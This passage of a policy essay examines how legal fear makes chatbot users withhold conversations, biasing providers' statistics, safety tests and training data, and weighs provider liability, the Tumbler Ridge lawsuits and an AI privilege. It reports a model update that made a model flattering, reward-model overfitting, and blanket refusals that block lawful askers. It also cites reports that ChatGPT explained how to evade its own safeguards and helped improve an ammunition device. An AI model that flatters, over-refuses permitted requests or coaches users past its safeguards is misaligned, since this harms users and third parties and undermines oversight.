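For example, take one million conversations, of which 2% concern the harm. After some alarming news, 30% of those disappear, along with 3% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

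| | About the harm | About anything else | Total | Share about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Some hold back | 14,000 | 950,600 | 964,600 | 1.45% |

The mean of r is 0.9646 and the covariance is about −0.0053, so the formula gives a bias of −0.55 percentage points, which matches the table. A 30% loss is a severe case. The fall in sensitive searches after the Snowden leaks was closer to 10%. If 10% of the conversations about the harm disappeared and nobody else held back, the observed share would be 1.80%.

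A detector that finds 80% of the conversations about the harm would flag 16,000 when everyone asks and 11,200 when some hold back. If the provider had released a new model in the same month, its staff could easily conclude that the model had cut the harm by 30%. Total traffic would be down by only 3.5%, which normal growth could hide. Testing the detector would not reveal the mistake, because it would still find 80% of the conversations about the harm that take place. But it would find only 56% of the original 20,000, and the people it misses may still be taking the two drugs together.

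Vagueness is even harder to notice. Suppose the 6,000 people keep asking but leave out the second drug, so the detector catches only one in five of them. It would flag 12,400 conversations, and total traffic wouldn't fall.

### When reweighting corrects the bias

Pollsters who reach too few young people give more weight to the ones they do reach. A provider can do the same if it knows which groups have gone quiet. Imagine that 100,000 of the million conversations come from a state with a harsh new law, where 11% concern the harm, and 900,000 come from elsewhere, where 1% do. Half of all conversations from the state then disappear, whatever their subject. The observed share falls from 2% to 1.53%. But the harm still accounts for 11% of what remains in the state, so the provider can restore the state's old weight of one tenth:

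0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

Reweighting fails if people in the state avoid only the conversations about the harm. If half of those conversations disappear and no others do, the harm's share in the state drops to 5.8%, and the same calculation gives 1.48%. Reweighting works only if, within each group, the chance of a conversation disappearing is unrelated to what the provider is measuring. Fear of legal trouble will often violate this condition, because people are afraid to discuss particular subjects.

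Ratings raise the same difficulty. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) note that dissatisfied users are more likely to click a rating button, which makes a chatbot look worse than it is. Their method sorts conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations, rated or not. They tested it on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, and simulated which users would leave a rating. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best version was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough advance information on how often people click thumbs-up and by how much thumbs-down clicks outnumber those. Versions without that information were off by 22 to 33 points.

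Different situations can produce the same ratings. Suppose 1,000 conversations on a topic bring in 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Half the users might have been satisfied, with 2% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied ones leaving a rating. Or 80% might have been satisfied, with 1.25% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leaving a rating. Both explanations fit the counts exactly, so more analysis of the same ratings can't show which is correct.

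The result is encouraging for providers because they can get the extra information from their own records. But Morandi and Viswanathan chose the pattern of missing ratings themselves, and real users may behave differently. A provider can also count the conversations that nobody rated, but not the questions that users never asked.

### What a provider can know without r

Even if a provider has no idea who held back, it can set limits on the true share, provided it knows how many conversations are missing. In the first example, 35,400 are missing. If none of them concerned the harm, the true share is 1.4%, and if all of them did, it is 4.94%. In general, if the provider sees a fraction s of all conversations and a share p of those concern the harm, then

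s × p ≤ true share ≤ s × p + (1 − s)

These limits quickly become too wide to be useful as more people leave. If 10% of conversations were missing and the observed share was still 1.45%, the true share could be anywhere from 1.3% to 11.3%. Providers also rarely know how many conversations are missing, because they would need to know how many people would otherwise have asked.

The provider can narrow the range by making an assumption about how likely conversations about the harm are to survive compared with other conversations. If they are less likely to survive, but at least half as likely, the true share must lie between 1.45% and 2.86%. That would be precise enough for many decisions, but the provider can't check the assumption from the logs. It would need outside evidence, such as the anonymous survey suggested earlier.

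### Who is missing from the usage studies

The best-known study of chatbot use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's analysis of 1.5 million conversations. It describes its sample as "representative", but according to the Indian Express's *OpenAI study on ChatGPT usage trends*, the sample excluded everyone who had opted out of model training, along with several other groups. OpenAI (2026) has since turned the study into a regular public series called Signals, intended to inform decisions about jobs, education and policy. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists similar exclusions.

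OpenAI also uses conversations to predict how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older test built from difficult prompts. The conversations are therefore valuable for safety, but again they came only from people who allowed OpenAI to use them.

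| Study | Conversations | Excludes training opt-outs | Other exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.5 million | Yes | Under-18s, logged-out users, banned, deactivated or deleted accounts, Enterprise |
| OpenAI Signals | 1.8 million | Yes | Under-18s, deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, Enterprise |
| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million | Yes | Temporary chats, OpenAI employees, Enterprise, software developers' traffic, chats with attachments |

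There are good reasons for these exclusions. Studying people who have opted out would defeat the purpose of the opt-out, and Williams and colleagues state that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. But the exclusions remove many of the people who took precautions. For example, Signals omits someone who asks about an abortion and then deletes the conversation. Leaving out banned accounts also makes the series unsuitable for measuring misuse.

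Newer figures have a similar gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. That analysis left out banned users, under-18s and anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after opening an account.

No provider appears to have published the share of its users who opt out of training. Christakis reports that all the major providers have trained on consumer conversations by default since Anthropic gave up its earlier policy in September 2025. Opting out has been inconvenient. ChatGPT users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) had to give up their chat history or find a form linked from a help article. Google users still face a similar choice, according to Christakis, because turning off the activity setting generally stops Gemini from saving chats. People who opt out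 anyway probably care more about privacy than the average user and may have more sensitive things to ask.

The nearest available figure comes from the survey of privacy controls described earlier, in which 14% of participants had used a training opt-out in emotional-support conversations. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 11% of the messages they studied involved personal reflection, exploration or play. If we assume, purely for illustration, that 14% of all ChatGPT messages came from people who had opted out, the true share could be anywhere from 9.5% to 23.5%. The upper limit is absurd because it would require people who opt out to write about nothing else. If they wrote such messages twice as often as other users, the true share would be 12.5%. An error of that size would hardly matter for a study of general ChatGPT use, but it could matter a great deal for a study of a rare legal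 or medical problem.

### Training on the people who remain

OpenAI's account of the failed GPT-4o update explains how user ratings can affect a model. During one stage of training, the model writes several responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The episode is evidence that feedback can harm a model, but it concerns users who did click, so it is not evidence that missing feedback caused harm.

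Meta had a comparable problem with its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a model that the company improved partly with data from users. Meta compared versions using reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, while one trained on internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. One measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9% with version 12, so the internal reward model turned out to be the better guide. Meta's developers concluded that they had fitted the model too closely to the user traffic in their training data, and they now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. A provider could use the same check for a chilling effect if it had a second source of data from people who felt safe.

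Missing feedback on a good answer can also mislead developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's researchers chose the "love" reaction as their main training signal, partly because people who used it were more likely to come back. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a missing reaction doesn't mean dislike, and that some responses are more likely than others to get any reaction at all. A woman who receives accurate advice about abortion pills may not want to add a "love" reaction to the record of her conversation. If she has opted out of training, a rating can override that choice, which gives her another reason not to react.

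Vague questions can also distort training in the opposite direction. The waiter might give a thumbs-up to the answer that tips are taxable, since it correctly answers what he typed. Training on that rating would then reward a general reply, even though he needed a lawyer.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence that the choice of raters changes a model. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, then trained copies of seven models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, such as women and men, or liberals and conservatives. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained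 on conservatives'. The differences were only about 3 to 5 percentage points, and training on ratings of one quality did not significantly change the other.

This suggests that a moderate chilling effect would change a model only slightly through this route. Ali and colleagues replaced all of one group's ratings with another's, whereas fear would probably remove only some. How they combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority's view. But political or demographic groups are a poor substitute for people with legally risky problems, who may know things about an answer that no other rater does. For example, only someone who has tried to declare two years of missing income can report that the chatbot's instructions for doing it didn't work.

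Giving every group an equal say would be hard even if everyone spoke freely. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that existing reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to take a group's point of view was not enough to fix this. A developer who finds such a mismatch therefore can't assume that fear caused it.

No public study appears to have tested every step from legal risk to a worse model. Researchers would have to show that a legal threat made people withhold conversations or ratings, that the loss changed the training data, and that a model trained on the changed data gave worse answers than one trained on the full data. A provider could test the last step today by removing a random sample of sensitive conversations from its training data, training a second model on the rest, and comparing the two models.

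### Why the loss might be small

Chatbot providers have so many conversations that losing some adds little random error, but this volume doesn't reduce the bias that arises when users hold back. With a million conversations, chance would put the estimate of 2% off by about 0.03 percentage points either way. The bias in the example was 0.55 points, about 20 times as much. With a hundred million conversations, the random error would shrink to 0.003 points, but the bias would still be 0.55 points.

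Large numbers do help with discovering a harm, though. The provider in the example still has 14,000 conversations about the drug interaction, which is plenty to notice it. A problem would stay hidden only if it were rare or if almost all users stopped mentioning it. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of conversations, or 3 in 100,000. If a fault arose only in conversations that nine out of ten people had stopped having, it would need to be ten times as common to reach that level in the data.

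Williams and colleagues also offer some evidence that imperfect data can be good enough. When they repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had agreed to share, the results were weaker but still informative. In the predictions based on OpenAI's own data, the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the model's tools behaved. Changes in what users were asking mattered less. In one case, the simulation underestimated a form of cheating with a calculator tool by a factor of 21.

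These results weaken the case that missing conversations are a major problem for safety testing. But Williams and colleagues compared consenting users at one time with consenting users at another. They did not test whether people who had opted out asked about different things, so both the prediction and the later check could have missed a harm confined to those people.

The most skilled offenders probably hide already, and a provider would probably lose little if they became more careful. They can use false identities or run an open model on their own computers. But people such as the Florida man who told ChatGPT about his plans were not hiding. A provider can also have the data and fail to act on it, as in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already flagged the account.

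If offenders stay and lawful users leave, misuse might become easier to detect, because a provider's staff would have fewer innocent questions about poisons to read. But the lawful users who still ask would look more suspicious, as in the painkiller example.

Some of the missing conversations may also be misuse that the law was meant to stop. If the example had been about abusive images rather than drugs, and the 6,000 missing requests had come from people who had stopped making such images, the fall from 16,000 flagged conversations to 11,200 would be a success. The provider's figures would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the provider would need a measure that doesn't depend on what users type, such as reports from victims or calls to poison centres. If flagged conversations about a drug interaction fell by 30% while hospitals treated as many cases as before, the most likely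 explanation would be that people had stopped telling the chatbot about it.

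## Would making the provider liable solve the problem?

If the law made AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause, users might worry less about being blamed for an output. But the companies would have more reason to refuse questions, read conversations and report people, which could frighten users in a different way.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The economic case for provider liability goes back to the law professor Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It should therefore place the loss on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, because that party will then take the precautions that cost less than the accidents they would prevent.

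When a simple prompt has an unlawful result, the provider can usually prevent the harm at lower cost than users can. To take invented numbers, suppose that people ask a chatbot for ten million poems and song lyrics in a year, and that 1% of the answers copy a protected text. If each copy does $10 of harm, the total is $1 million. A filter that costs the provider $200,000 could catch 90% of the copies and prevent $900,000 of harm. Users can't tell which answers are copies, so they would have to check all ten million, which would cost $10 million at $1 of effort each. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible in the GEMA case, though because of OpenAI's control over the output rather than the cost of prevention.

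Deliberate evasion is different, because a man who keeps rewording a request until he gets an abusive image of his neighbour could prevent the harm simply by stopping. The provider would have to anticipate every trick, and a filter strict enough to defeat the most persistent user would also block many lawful requests. But a man who uses false names or has no money may never pay his victim, so the threat of damages does little to deter him. The provider may also be able to cheaply stop all users from using a trick once it has worked a few times.

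Professionals who rely on an AI system can easily catch some of its mistakes but not others. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and a doctor can check a suggested dose against a reference book and the patient in front of her. But a doctor is unlikely to notice that a model slightly overstates the dose for one group of patients, because each answer looks plausible by itself. The provider can find that fault by testing thousands of answers, and can then fix it or warn doctors.

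Making the provider liable does not automatically free the user from liability, since a victim can often sue both. The provider can also use its terms of service to pass the cost back to the user, as xAI is trying to do with Terry Harwood. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, they will reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them is legally liable. Chatbot users don't bargain over the terms, and most probably never read them, so a rule that makes the provider bear the loss would need to limit how much of it the terms can shift back to users.

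In the United States, Section 230 might block a claim against the provider. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, explains why this defence is weaker when the company's own system wrote the disputed words. The statute protects a company only from liability for other people's content, and a company that is even partly responsible for creating information counts as its supplier. In a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, an appeals court denied protection for discriminatory questions that the site required users to answer, but kept it for an open comment box, which the court regarded as a neutral tool.

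xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool" would suit that test. A chat window does resemble the comment box, because people can type whatever they like, but Roommates.com did not write their comments for them. Villanueva notes that no court has yet set a clear rule for a platform whose chatbot tells users whether a post is genuine.

### Why a liable provider might refuse

A provider that must pay for every harm will compare what an answer earns with what it might cost in court. Let r be what the provider gains by answering, v what the answer is worth to the asker, q the chance that it leads to a successful claim, and D the damages. If the damages match the harm, the provider will refuse answers that are worth giving whenever

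r < qD < v

Take the woman whose father took his heart tablets twice, and suppose that a good answer is worth $50 to her. If one such answer in 100,000 leads to a claim for $1 million, the expected cost is $10. Refusing has a cost too, because she may stop using the chatbot, as some users did after refusals in Kireyev's study. If the chance of losing her is 10% and she is worth $20 to the company, answering gains it $2. It therefore refuses, which saves it $8 and costs her $50. (These numbers are invented.)

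A negligence rule reduces this problem because a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A company could meet that standard by testing its model on overdose questions and having it tell people when to call an ambulance. It could then answer the woman without worrying about any remaining claims. But courts have barely begun to decide what reasonable care means for a chatbot, and Calfee and Craswell showed that an uncertain standard can make defendants too cautious.

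Some extra caution from providers would be welcome. According to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the users to the authorities, which the law did not require.

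If OpenAI had been liable for what those users did with the guides, its executives would have had more reason to tolerate refusals, including refusals to health researchers, and to find out who was asking. A company that wants to serve researchers while stopping poisoners has to read more conversations, and it may keep them longer to prove that it was careful. Users who fear a record of their questions would then have more to fear, even though the law was aimed at the company.

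### What websites did after FOSTA

American websites faced a similar choice in 2018, when Congress passed FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. It made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and removed Section 230's protection from some related claims. Craigslist closed its American personals section within days of the Senate's vote, before the president signed the bill. Many of the section's users had only been looking for a date. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist in Oregon, joined a lawsuit challenging the law after losing the Craigslist section where he found clients.

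In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA but read it narrowly, as a ban on aiding and abetting prostitution. The ruling came too late to prevent Craigslist from closing its personals section, which it had done five years earlier. Actual enforcement had little to do with that decision, since a 2021 GAO review found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new offence.

The GAO also reported that investigators were finding it harder to gather tips and evidence, partly because platforms had moved abroad. A law meant to expose traffickers may therefore have made them harder to find. This is the closest parallel to losing oversight signals from chatbots.

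The evidence on the people affected is weaker. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers about what had changed. Most online respondents said they had become less financially secure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who had suffered were probably more willing to take part. The FBI had also seized Backpage, the leading site for sex work advertisements, five days before FOSTA became law. Respondents could hardly separate the effects of the two events, and the same problem affects the GAO's finding about platforms moving abroad.

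FOSTA is good evidence that companies may withdraw a lawful service to avoid liability. It is much weaker evidence about whether users become afraid to ask, because Koszyk stopped advertising on Craigslist when the section closed. Germany's NetzDG also put pressure on companies, but the study of Facebook pages described earlier found no fall in comments. That law imposed fines mainly for systematic failures in handling complaints, so a network had less reason to worry about any one post. The difference suggests the form of liability matters, although the two laws also dealt with very different kinds of speech.

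### Tumbler Ridge

Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are testing how far a provider is responsible for a dangerous user. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the fullest account of their current state. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, in June 2025 but did not alert the police. She opened another account and kept using the chatbot.

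On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told police about the banned account.

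Survivors, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. Some of the cases were filed after mediation failed. In Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the province's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 new suits by witnesses on OpenAI's decision to walk away from the talks and called that decision disgraceful.

OpenAI and Altman wanted the court to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. They cited British Columbia's privacy law, the ongoing police investigation, and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what providers may disclose of their users' communications. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request. She noted that the province itself opposed secrecy, that the police had not asked for it, and that the press had already published much of the material. She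 ordered the release of the conversations on 8 December, except for passages containing guidance on explosives and other weapons.

The plaintiffs had also asked Corley to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. CP24 also summarises two Mother Jones reports, one of which quotes unnamed sources. According to the reports, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its safeguards, praised an ammunition device she had made, and then helped her improve it. If ChatGPT did give advice on evading its safeguards, that complicates the argument that the person who evades them can always prevent the harm most easily, because the provider could have stopped its own system from explaining how.

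The ruling also shows that suing the provider does not keep the user's conversations out of court. To prove that a chatbot gave dangerous answers, a plaintiff needs to show what the user typed and how the chatbot replied. Van Rootselaar is dead and much of what she wrote was already public, so a judge might well protect the conversations of a living user who had done nothing wrong. But Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts go further and hold that it does not apply, users will lose the protection of one of the few statutes that limit what a provider may hand over.

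### Did the shooting change OpenAI's policies?

On 28 April 2026, eleven weeks after the shooting, OpenAI published the referral policy described earlier. Under the policy, OpenAI also closes a banned person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, which it had failed to do with Van Rootselaar. But the policy does not mention Tumbler Ridge or explain how its criteria differ from those of June 2025.

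OpenAI had promised to be more proactive after shootings by ChatGPT users, so those shootings probably influenced its approach to referrals. The role of the lawsuits is less clear. Altman's apology, bad publicity and pressure from the Canadian authorities could all have led to the same changes without any threat of damages.

In May, OpenAI also announced updates that pick up signs of risk as they build up over longer stretches of conversation (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). Such a system might detect someone drifting towards violence when no single message would reveal it. But it also means that what a person said last week can affect how the chatbot treats her today.

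New limits on answers followed on 30 October. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even if the detail is available elsewhere online. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons. OpenAI wrote that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how an attack affected a community and how to spot warning signs.

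These limits will stop some people with lawful reasons for asking from getting an answer. A head teacher reviewing her school's security might want to know how an earlier attacker got inside, and a historian might want to compare several attacks in detail. Explaining their reasons would not get either of them an answer. A fixed rule has one small advantage for users who fear a record of their questions, since they gain nothing by revealing why they want to know.

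Another of the October changes has the opposite effect. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT how much she hates the former husband who beat her, and a few days later asks how to make her front door harder to force open. If the system misreads her anger, it could withhold a useful answer that it would have given had she not mentioned him.

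The limits for teenagers are broader. ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even if the teenager shows no sign of violent intent. An adult whom OpenAI's age prediction mistakes for a teenager has to either accept a restricted answer or prove her age by giving evidence of her identity to Persona, an outside verification company.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny points out that the announcement contains no figures for chats ended, accounts paused or adults wrongly treated as teenagers. The changes were due to begin only in the following weeks, so nobody outside the company can yet measure their effects. Someone who is refused has still asked her question, so the refusal has a chilling effect only if she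 expects trouble next time and keeps a lawful question to herself.

It is unknown whether the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits caused the October limits. Reuters reports in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) that the limits came amid growing scrutiny of the risks to young users and of AI companies' role in detecting threats. When OpenAI announced the limits, no court had held it liable for the shooting. Researchers could look for the effect of liability by comparing OpenAI with providers that faced similar publicity but no lawsuits, though there may be too few providers for a convincing comparison. Internal documents that emerge in the lawsuits might be more informative.

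### Bills that pull in opposite directions

Members of Congress have proposed both more liability for AI developers and less. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Their November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also promised civil penalties and freedom for states to adopt stronger rules.

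Another Democrat, Lori Trahan, proposed the CLAIM Act in October. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.

Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield AI developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' tools to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it tends to fail. The shield would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

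| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Announced as a draft in October |
| RISE Act | Shield developers when professionals use their tools | Introduced in June 2025, apparently without further progress |

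None of these is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later.

The RISE Act partly follows Calabresi's logic. It leaves responsibility with the professional, who can check an answer, and pushes the developer to reveal faults that the professional could not find alone. But disclosing a fault does not fix it, and the developer may be able to fix it more easily than thousands of doctors can work around it. The bill would also do nothing for people who ask a chatbot directly. It might give the developer immunity if the waiter's accountant got bad advice from an AI tool about the waiter's undeclared tips, but it would not apply if the waiter asked the chatbot himself.

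The SAFE AI Act's liability rule seems to fit AI agents best, since they carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to chase an unpaid invoice and the agent breaks into the customer's email, neither she nor the developer intended the break-in, and the developer is better placed to prevent it. The case would be harder if the user had deliberately got the agent to break in. The SAFE AI Act and the RISE Act could conflict if a pharmacist's agent sent the wrong medicine to a patient. The SAFE AI Act might entitle the patient to compensation as a third party, while the RISE Act might protect the developer because a professional was using the tool.

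### Designing safely and reporting users

A provider can often make its product safer without finding out who is asking. It can filter out copied lyrics, correct a wrong dose or have the chatbot recommend a tax lawyer. The law already contains duties of this kind. Villanueva points to the US Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive products, and to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their design creates.

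The Digital Services Act contains a separate duty to report. Under Article 18, a hosting service that learns of something suggesting a serious crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. It is debatable whether a private chatbot counts as a hosting service. But the Act shows that lawmakers can impose a duty to design safely and a duty to report separately, and only the duty to report directly adds to an asker's record risk. (Safer design can add to it indirectly, as OpenAI's age checks do.)

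A duty to report can also produce far more reports than its supporters intend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider would owe $10 million for failing to report someone who went on to attack, while a mistaken report costs it only $100 in staff time. The provider would save money, on average, by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking was above 1 in 100,000. Among people at that threshold, it would report 99,999 harmless users for every attacker. It has little reason to be more selective, because mistaken reports mostly hurt the harmless users. Those users may then hide their violent thoughts, as Edwards suggested patients did when therapists had a duty to warn.

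Still, a report can save a life, as OpenAI's alert about the Florida man who was threatening his former girlfriend may have done. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting in Tumbler Ridge eight months later, because the police would have had to find grounds to act and then keep Van Rootselaar away from weapons.

The negligence cases could create a duty to report without any new statute. If the plaintiffs win because of what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, other providers can respond by changing their chatbots' answers. But a win based on OpenAI not calling the police would give those providers a strong reason to report more of their users.

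## Which protections could restore candour, and what would they cost?

A user who no longer worries about liability for an output may still worry about the record of what she typed. Lawmakers could restrict who may obtain that record, or promise not to punish people who report problems. Providers could make themselves unable to read conversations, or study them only in aggregate.

| Protection | Risk it reduces | Evidence that people would behave differently | Main cost |
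|---|---|---|---|
| AI privilege and strict warrant rules | Courts and police using a conversation | A small effect in surveys and in one medical trial | Lost evidence |
| Safe harbours | Punishment for reporting or testing for faults | Decades of aviation reports, but no controlled test | Some violations go unpunished |
| Chats the provider cannot read | The provider disclosing, leaking or reporting a conversation | Very little | Most oversight signals |
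| Statistics about groups of users | Staff reading conversations | Some from surveys, none from chatbots | No way to find one person in danger |

### An AI privilege

In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that society might need an "AI privilege", because talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that existing law already protects more than most commentators think. Courts have long extended attorney-client privilege to helpers who are not lawyers if the client needs them to get legal services. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the leading case, the court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer had found and one the client had brought along. Roth and Wexler therefore think Rakoff put too much weight on whether Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, but they accept that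 Heppner might have lost anyway.

Under their test, a client who used a chatbot to organise her records before meeting her lawyer might be protected. The waiter with two years of undeclared tips would not be, because he has no lawyer. Work-product protection wouldn't help him either, because he is not preparing for a lawsuit, and Curl and Kshirsagar point out that it doesn't extend to ordinary tax questions. Only a new privilege would help him. Congress could create one, and so could a federal judge, as the Supreme Court did for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The judge would have to conclude that the privilege serves interests important enough to outweigh the need for evidence.

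Peter Swire, a privacy scholar, told Quartz that he could imagine a privilege in "limited circumstances", where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a lawyer or doctor (*Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*). The announcement would also tell users when they were protected, which they would need to know for the privilege to make them more candid.

*AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out the harder problems a broader privilege would raise. Many conversations mix legal or medical questions with other topics. Lawmakers would need exceptions for fraud and imminent threats, and a way to stop people from passing damaging documents through a chatbot just to hide them from a court. It would also be hard to justify keeping a conversation from a judge while the provider used it for training or advertising. Christakis makes the same point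 and concludes that providers should first restrict their own use of sensitive conversations.

A privilege would not stop police from seizing a conversation. Roth and Wexler report that in June 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to let privilege block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts. Privilege applies after the seizure, when a separate team or a court-appointed expert may go through the material and remove what the prosecutors may not use. This would help a user who fears a conviction a good deal, but it would help one who fears embarrassment less, because somebody still reads the conversation. A rule about evidence also would not stop a provider from reporting a user to the police, unless lawmakers restricted referrals as well.

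### Do promises of confidentiality make people more candid?

In Kolmogorov Law's poll, 76% of chatbot users wanted the government to require a privilege, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle. But the poll can't show whether they would tell chatbots more if they had one.

Survey researchers have studied for decades whether promises of confidentiality make people more willing to reveal private facts. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 paper by Eleanor Singer and colleagues, pooled the experiments and found that stronger promises generally had no effect on people's response to surveys, but helped slightly when the questions were sensitive. If chatbot users react the same way, a legal privilege would make them slightly more willing to ask about sensitive subjects, such as undeclared income, and would not affect other questions.

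A medical experiment gives a rough idea of how much a promise of confidentiality can increase candour. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes how 562 Californian teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Of the teenagers who heard no promise, 39% were willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either kind of promise. More than half of those who heard a promise were still unwilling, so either they had other concerns or they did not believe the doctor.

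Fewer teenagers said they would go back to the doctor after a promise of confidentiality with exceptions (62%) than after a complete one (72%). An AI privilege would certainly have exceptions, so the lower figure is the better guide. However, the teenagers were responding to a recording and reporting only what they intended to do.

In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues measured people's behaviour by posting questionnaires about sex, money, work or leisure to 8,000 American addresses in 2008. Some covering letters gave a one-in-ten chance that someone would connect the reader's name with the answers, and others gave a one-in-a-million chance. Some also described the harm that could follow, such as a partner discovering an affair.

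| What the letter mentioned | Share of questionnaires returned |
|---|---|
| Neither risk nor harm | 28.6% |
| One in a million, no harm | 29.9% |
| One in a million, with harm | 28.7% |
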